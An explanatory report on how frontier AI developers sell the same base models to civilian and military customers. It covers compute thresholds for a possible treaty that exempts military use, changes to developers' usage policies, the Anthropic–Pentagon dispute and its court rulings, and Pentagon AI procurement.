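# Frontier AI companies that supply the same base models to civilian and defense customers, and what this means for a treaty that exempts military use

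## What is shared when civilian and military customers use the same AI model?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, interpret images and work through tasks with many steps. The best known are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their main customers are the public and ordinary businesses, but armed forces have also become customers since 2024. In 2026 eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to deploy their AI on the US Defense Department's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, told the outlet that access to several models would give military users "the same capabilities civilians have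 in their everyday lives".

The overlap goes beyond office software. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) surveyed drones, ships and command systems that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They report that many of these systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, and they call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". But their survey ranges from exploding drones to planning software, so it doesn't measure how much a particular commercial model has in common with its military counterpart. Measuring that requires tracing the model from training to customer.

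### From one training run to two kinds of customer

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, images and other data from across the internet. In pretraining, they feed billions or trillions of these examples to a neural network, which is made of simple processing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength, called weights. The training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

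A base model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers that is not inherently civilian or military. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it or train it further.

Post-training turns the base model into a product customers want. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen dataset, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. Developers also use post-training to teach the model which requests to refuse. This is the first stage at which the civilian and military versions can differ. A company may use the same post-training for all customers, or it may add a further round for a government customer, for example to change what the model refuses.

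The software around a model can differ between customers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The surrounding software includes the safety stack, which is the set of filters, monitoring and other safeguards that a developer runs around a model. A filter that blocks a dangerous question is separate from the weights, so a company can remove or replace it for one customer without new training, and two customers using the same weights can get different answers.

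Civilian and military use differ more visibly in hosting. Most civilian customers never handle the weights. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, though anyone can download an open-weight model. The military cannot always send its data to such servers. The US Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the data on them may be. Level 5 covers controlled but unclassified information, level 6 covers classified data, and level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. The department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, runs at level 5, and by the department's count more than 1.3 million of its personnel used it in the first five months. A model that works on classified data has to run inside a level 6 or 7 environment, so a copy of its weights has to be there.

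The last element is the usage policy, the developer's list of what customers may and may not do with its models. A military contract can replace parts of this policy or go as far as an all-lawful-purposes clause, which lets the armed forces use the model for anything the law permits. Terms of this kind were at issue in the dispute that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic in early 2026.

After release, developers keep improving a model by fine-tuning it further, without repeating pretraining. The civilian and government versions can therefore both change many times while their shared base model stays the same.

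Civilian and military versions of the same base model share nearly all of their training computation. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation spent on pretraining. The largest share it found was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model. Developers have relied more on post-training since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to that stage and to extra computation when the model is used. Even a small amount of additional computation can make a large difference, since estimates cited in *Training Compute Thresholds* suggest that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

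Companies could build separate base models for military customers, but developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they have a commercial reason to build one and sell it to both. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that commercial models carry personal data from their training sets and give adversaries more ways to attack the military systems that depend on them, so it may be necessary to insulate those systems from commercial models. A military that followed this advice would have to pay for its own pretraining or for a base model that nobody else uses.

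### Why a treaty might limit training

Proposals to limit the training of large models come mostly from people who fear what future models could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability before researchers know how to control it. It adds that governments that don't share this fear might still want a halt, because of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, or because a sudden military advantage could tempt a state to strike first.

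Training is a good point at which to intervene because it is hard to hide. The most advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that favours a global pause estimate that a training run well beyond today's frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were only answering customers' requests. Control gets harder once training ends, because running a copied model takes far fewer chips and no one can recall an open-weight model.

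Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the amount of computation in advance, and an outsider can check it, at least in principle. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the jurisdictions it covers, including the EU, the US and the UK, has set up an independent technical means of verifying the figures that companies report.

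A deeper weakness of the measure is that each link between computation and risk is loose. More computation tends to lower a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler therefore call training computation a "very crude proxy for risk" and recommend it only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. A treaty that prohibits training runs above a set amount of computation relies on the measure much more than they recommend. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that restricting large runs is an imprecise way to reduce risk, but defends it as a possible marginal gain in safety when the stakes are high.

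### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in operations, which are single elementary calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, so the unit is commonly abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation. A threshold is based on the total number of operations in the whole training run, not on a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

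The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for its AI Act describe two ways to estimate the total. A company that knows its hardware can use

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak which the chips actually achieve. A company that knows its model can often use

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (in effect, the weights) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter per token when the model makes its prediction and four when the algorithm works out the correction. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens thus comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The European Union's Joint Research Centre, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose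 AI Models*, presents the same pair of approaches and lists complex model designs among the hard cases. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

Regulators already use such totals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26. Among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the thresholds for an outright ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

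For shared models, the choice of which operations to count may matter more than the threshold itself. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, since developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and recalculating each time would be a heavy burden. The European Commission counts cumulatively, so if a company builds a new model on existing weights, the new model's total includes the computation behind those weights. But if the company trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, a technique called distillation, the computation used to train the old model need not count. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training runs. Depending on the rule, a government version of a large commercial model could count as an enormous run, a modest one or no new run at all.

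### Exempting by use and exempting by development

Armed forces are likely to resist limits on their own AI, and a treaty could accommodate them in one of two ways. A use-based exemption depends on what people use a model for. If an army and a hospital run the same weights, the treaty covers only the hospital's use, and a model's status can change with each new customer. A development-based exemption depends on who trained the model, or why. A defense ministry's own training run might be exempt from the start, while a commercial run would stay under the limit even if the military became the model's main customer.

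Under a use-based rule, a government would have to prove its case with evidence from deployment, such as contracts, networks and records of what operators did. A development-based rule would instead require evidence about the training, including who paid for it, who gave the instructions and what they said the model was for.

Development-based wording has loose precedents. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let an international technical body authorise larger training runs for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so the exemption depends on the purpose of the run. Military work is not among the draft's named examples. The protocol on blinding laser weapons covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which also makes the designer's purpose part of the test.

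No treaty that limits the training of AI models is in force, with or without a military exemption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist. Hsiao (September 2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao also reported that the executive who had proposed a slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be impossible.

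Military AI has no binding standards either, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and diplomats largely handle it separately from other AI issues. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, discusses a setback in the talks on an autonomous weapons treaty and the distinct dynamics of military questions. If that separation lasts, a future agreement on model development might well exempt military use and leave it to the other negotiations.

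### An invented example: the treaty, company C and model M

The following case is invented. The treaty, the company and the model do not exist, and the numbers are round for convenience.

The example treaty limits training runs above 10^26 operations and exempts "military use". Company C trains a base model, M, with 10^27 operations and sells it to the public. C then makes a government version of M with a further 10^25 operations of post-training, 1% of the original. (The sums leave out the post-training of the public version.)

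| Computation | Operations | Compared with the limit | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of base model M | 10^27 | 10 times the limit | The public and the government |
| Post-training of the government version | 10^25 | One tenth of the limit | The government only |
| Both together | 1.01 × 10^27 | Slightly over 10 times the limit | The government only |

Suppose C has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and gets half of that peak out of them. The European Commission's hardware formula then gives about 234 days for training M and less than two and a half days for the extra training for the government. If the treaty borrowed the Commission's 30% margin of error, the permitted error on M alone would be 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the computation C did specifically for its government customer.

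The post-training run is well under the limit on its own and needs no exemption. The run that produced M exceeds the limit, and it serves both civilian and military customers. Its 10^27 operations can't be divided into civilian and military ones, because every user of M relies on all of them. No one has yet used M for anything when C starts that run. The treaty's exemption covers uses, but its limit applies to a training run that serves both kinds of customer.

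## How did AI developers come to allow military use?

A defense ministry normally needs the developer's permission to run a commercial model. Until January 2024, the published rules of several leading developers prohibited most military work. Over the next thirteen months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each relaxed their rules. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed developers to go further and accept a clause allowing use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and court records of the dispute show in unusual detail how far a usage policy can limit military use.

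### Four policy changes

| Developer and date | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Users must not "develop or use weapons" or injure others. The military ban is gone. |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The same prohibitions for every customer | Selected agencies may use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Other prohibitions stay. |
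| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Policy text unchanged, but Meta permits use by US national security agencies and their contractors. |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

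OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies bind their customers, Meta's policy is a condition of the Llama licence, and Google's principles were a public promise about what the company itself would build.

OpenAI said it wanted a few universal principles that users could remember and apply. It still prohibited harming people and developing weapons, but it said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA on securing open-source software. Heidy Khlaif, an engineer who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, objected that a clear prohibition had given way to wording that stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. A ban on weapons alone still permits logistics, intelligence analysis and planning, which language models do well. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* criticizes the company for having "silently deleted"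 the old prohibition.

Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into contracts with particular agencies. Its announcement gave examples such as fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomacy to work. The company could later widen such exceptions contract by contract, and outsiders can't tell from the general policy how far they go. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platforms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

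Meta's ban on military use had kept out American contractors who respected Llama's licence, but it did not stop people who were willing to ignore it, because the model's weights are openly available. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world standard ahead of Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model. The security objection in *Mind the Gap* is strongest for open-weight models, because an adversary can download one and spend as long as it likes looking for weaknesses.

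Google made its pledge in 2018, after its engineers revolted against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google left Maven after the damaging internal fight, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, and then published a list of applications it would not pursue. When the company removed the list in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its own limits, and the Alphabet Workers Union objected that the company had not consulted employees or the public. The new text includes oversight and due diligence, which a company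 can also apply to a weapons contract.

### The Pentagon asks for every lawful use

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and for a time it was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. Anthropic's contracts for this work still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms when it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a large development agreement.

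Its position changed that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and to allow the department and its contractors and subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop the two it had always had.

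In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said the company accepted 98 or 99% of the uses the department wanted. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy data that private firms have collected, which mattered less when nobody could analyse it all. AI makes mass analysis practical without any change in the law, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent it.

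He argued that current models are too unpredictable to fire weapons without human involvement, and that a large force of armed robots would remove the soldiers who now decide whom to shoot. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, since adversaries might acquire them and democracies might one day need them. In private emails, he also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

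Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and technology, argued that the military couldn't depend on a supplier with a veto. In WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and that an autonomous counterattack in space would carry little risk. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones on its own to protect sleeping soldiers. Other officials told Axios that the military could not argue with a company over individual uses, either before or after they happened.

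The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the prohibited uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, two written exceptions would barely have limited it. But Michael's autonomous laser is hard to reconcile with Parnell's statement, and Amodei's example of surveillance was a practice he said was legal. The two sides disagreed about who should decide and about what "lawful" and "autonomous" covered.

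At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

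The two threats fit poorly together, since the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The contractor ban also went much further than cancelling a contract. Anthropic estimated in its filings that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

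### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the same day that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes parts of the contract. The main clause allows the department to use the AI system "for all lawful purposes", provided that use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.

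Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The February text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", as consistent with the listed legal authorities. After public criticism, the company announced new wording on 2 March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A further sentence extends the limit to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including when this uses commercially purchased personal data. This addition addresses the gap that Amodei had described three days earlier.

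OpenAI argues that it got stronger protections than Anthropic had. It says it has the same two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety stack and involves staff with security clearances, rather than relying mainly on a usage policy. It also argues that the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its terms. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke those terms. The company asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

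Critics doubt that the terms are binding. The weapons clause prohibits autonomous direction of weapons only where some rule already requires human control, and the department writes many of those rules. The excerpts cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which supports OpenAI's argument about later changes, but they attach no date to the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy". The directive itself requires testing, review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons outright.

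The surveillance wording has a similar weakness. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies have long treated the data on Americans that they gather while targeting foreigners as "incidental" and defended collecting it as legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance", a word the published excerpts don't define.

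OpenAI has not released the contract. The company says the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but Carson did not believe the contract contained such a provision. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only publishing the contract could settle the matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

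Some of these critics have interests of their own. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, Rozenshtein filed a brief supporting Anthropic's court case, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Whatever their motives, anyone can check their objections to the wording against the sentences that OpenAI published. The doubt about the NSA is harder to resolve without the rest of the contract.

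### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it under two different statutes. Harris and Cho of the Congressional Research Service trace both cases in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The case under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a defense procurement statute, went to Judge Rita Lin in California. The case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

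Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's order to federal agencies. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during a war with Iran.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had denied it a fair process before acting. The government had abandoned its main security argument, that Anthropic had secret access to models after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin found this hard to believe because the Pentagon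 had kept negotiating with the company after the designation. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so her ruling stopped the wider punishment without requiring the government to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

Supporters of the Pentagon thought the judge had missed the operational problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a problem arises when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

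The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could influence what the software did because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the judges held that this requires no malicious intent. They also relied on the model's past refusals of some government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

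The two courts differed most sharply over the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a response to failed contract talks and no causal link to Anthropic's public criticism. The courts also applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. The firm warns that the majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Every AI developer trains its own models, and most can update them, so the ability to "manipulate" a model would not distinguish a disfavoured supplier from any other.

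On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The Pentagon moves away from Claude

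The military still relied on Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 3 September Michael reaffirmed the designation despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. A week later, Michael confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). After the D.C. Circuit's ruling on 25 September, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

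Michael was less categorical on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a secondhand account of the interview, quotes his answer on whether the Pentagon still used Claude: "Not for sort of war activities". He added that it did not use Claude for its supply chain or for things Anthropic refused to do. His answer does not rule out other uses. In May he described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

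In the same interview he called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, and that a firm was a risk to the department's supply chain if weapons makers couldn't use its software. Those restrictions are much wider than the two that Anthropic was still defending in February, according to facts the California court treated as undisputed. His other argument, which he made in March, would apply even to those two narrow restrictions. He objected to a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model" because it could leave soldiers with ineffective equipment, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

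### Usage policies as a boundary

A treaty might try to use developers' own usage policies to separate civilian models from military ones. These policies are public, at least in general form, and are easier to inspect than model weights. But developers wrote them and could change them without outside approval. OpenAI removed its military ban by editing a web page, and Meta allowed military use without editing its policy. If company C in the invented example prohibits military use when it trains model M, then lifts the ban a year later, the weights and the 10^27 operations used to train them stay the same.

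Governments can also press developers to allow military use. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic with a standing procurement rule, a deadline and a ban that extended to Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic could afford to resist because its annualised revenue, mostly from civilian customers, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. A company that depended on defense work would have had less choice. Anthropic held out, but the Pentagon moved its work to developers that accepted broader terms and were not bound by Anthropic's two exceptions.

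Usage policies did have some effect. Anthropic's two limits stayed in its defense contracts throughout, and the Pentagon accepted them as long as having Claude mattered more to it than removing them. Public criticism helped OpenAI get clearer wording on surveillance within days. But the limits on Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model, so it could not have given an inspector evidence of compliance. A treaty that relied on such policies would depend on terms that one company can change, its largest government customer can bargain away, and neither has to publish in full.

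## What have armed forces bought from frontier AI companies?

Between June 2025 and May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with most of the leading American AI developers. It began by paying for prototypes, then gave its whole workforce a chatbot platform, and finally arranged to run commercial models on its classified networks. The sums it is known to have committed are small, and it has not disclosed most of the terms.

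| Date | Supplier | Purpose | Legal form | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Prototypes for combat and office work | Other transaction agreement | Up to $200 million, about $2 million committed at signing |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Prototypes of the same kind | Other transaction agreements for Anthropic and Google; a prototype agreement for xAI | Up to $200 million each |
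| October 2025 | OpenAI | "AI platform training" for US Cyber Command | Other transaction agreement | $3.5 million, all committed |
| May 2026 | Eight companies | AI on classified networks | "Agreements", some still unfinished when announced | None |

### The prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the four prototype awards. CDAO (2025) announced them together on 14 July, a month after OpenAI's award had become public. The awards were meant to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model works through a chain of tasks with some independence. The office called its policy "commercial-first". Before the awards, military staff could already use commercial models through intermediaries such as Ask Sage, which powers an Army workspace, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and battlefield work. A list of contracts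 with AI developers would miss these purchases.

The $200 million figure is a ceiling. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Nine months later, the entry in HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, still showed a total of about $2 million. An amendment had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. OpenAI may have earned more from the military through other contracts, but the entry doesn't support accounts that treat the ceilings as spending. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026) repeats a newsletter's claim that the Pentagon shared out $600 million among Anthropic, Google and xAI. That figure is the sum of three $200 million ceilings. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's lesser-known contract with Cyber Command committed more money than its prototype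 agreement had by then.

An other transaction agreement is a contract that is exempt from many ordinary federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon can put up to $500 million into a single agreement without notifying Congress, according to Infobae, citing an investigation by Wired. Each of the four ceilings is well below that amount.

One route to such an agreement is Tradewinds, a marketplace that CDAO runs. A company submits a video of no more than five minutes, and if evaluators accept it, officials can buy the product without another competition. An official told Wired that the department had made some awards in less than a week. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part in Tradewinds, though none has confirmed using it for its current contract. Only people with a government or military email address can browse the marketplace.

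CDAO has also said little about testing. It did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the department announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government came first, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. The other two arrived on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

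That was almost nine months after the launch. In June, OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The approval came after "months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

The Pentagon presented the new ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" in a secure setting. Staff can chat, upload files, organise projects and build custom assistants for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

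GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), but the number of users is a poor measure of how much the models contribute. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) anonymously that work taking four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes there. GenAI.mil had no API access, so other software could not call its models, and it did not work inside the official's inbox. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although the department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different systems. Even so, two customers can get very different amounts of work out of the same base model.

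### A 30-day deadline for new models

In the strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that ordered the "any lawful use" clause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also directed CDAO to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for choosing future models and wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He also told programme managers to design their systems so that outside suppliers could replace individual parts at commercial speed.

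The target is far shorter than past timelines. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret cloud, which is cut off from outside networks. Hegseth also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He accepted the added risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

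ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that security approval can take much longer than 30 days. It does not prove that CDAO has missed the target, which is for new models, because the delay involved a new supplier.

The deadline is also strong evidence that the Pentagon intends to buy the models civilians already have, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public. If CDAO meets its target, a treaty that slowed civilian releases would slow the military's supply too, even if it exempted military use.

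### Seven companies or eight

News reports differ on how many companies signed the classified-network agreements, partly because Oracle joined late. On the morning of 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* counts Google separately because its agreement had come to light earlier that week.

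Not all eight companies supply their own frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the group as a mix of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. SpaceX is on the list as the owner of xAI, which makes Grok. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July to ask why the department had chosen it.

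A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still finalising details. The announcements included no payment figures or dates for when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had full authorisation to operate on the classified networks.

Warren asked for the full text of the eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether any company had received narrower terms than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. She complained that Congress had learned nothing of the agreements' substance beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Warren is a critic of the administration and her letter is political, but it shows how little she had been able to find out, even though she had already asked in March.

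In September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Palantir's Maven had moved from Claude to other suppliers' models months earlier. He claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in praising the replacements. The switch gives some evidence that the model inside a military system can change while the system stays in service, which fits the memo's requirement for replaceable parts.

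### What the released contract papers contain

The public first saw the agreements in detail in September 2026, after The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes documents from all four 2025 agreements, with later amendments.

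The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to give the Pentagon access to their best language models. As advisers, all four would also comment on the department's AI strategy, brief it on model performance and likely advances, and join tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

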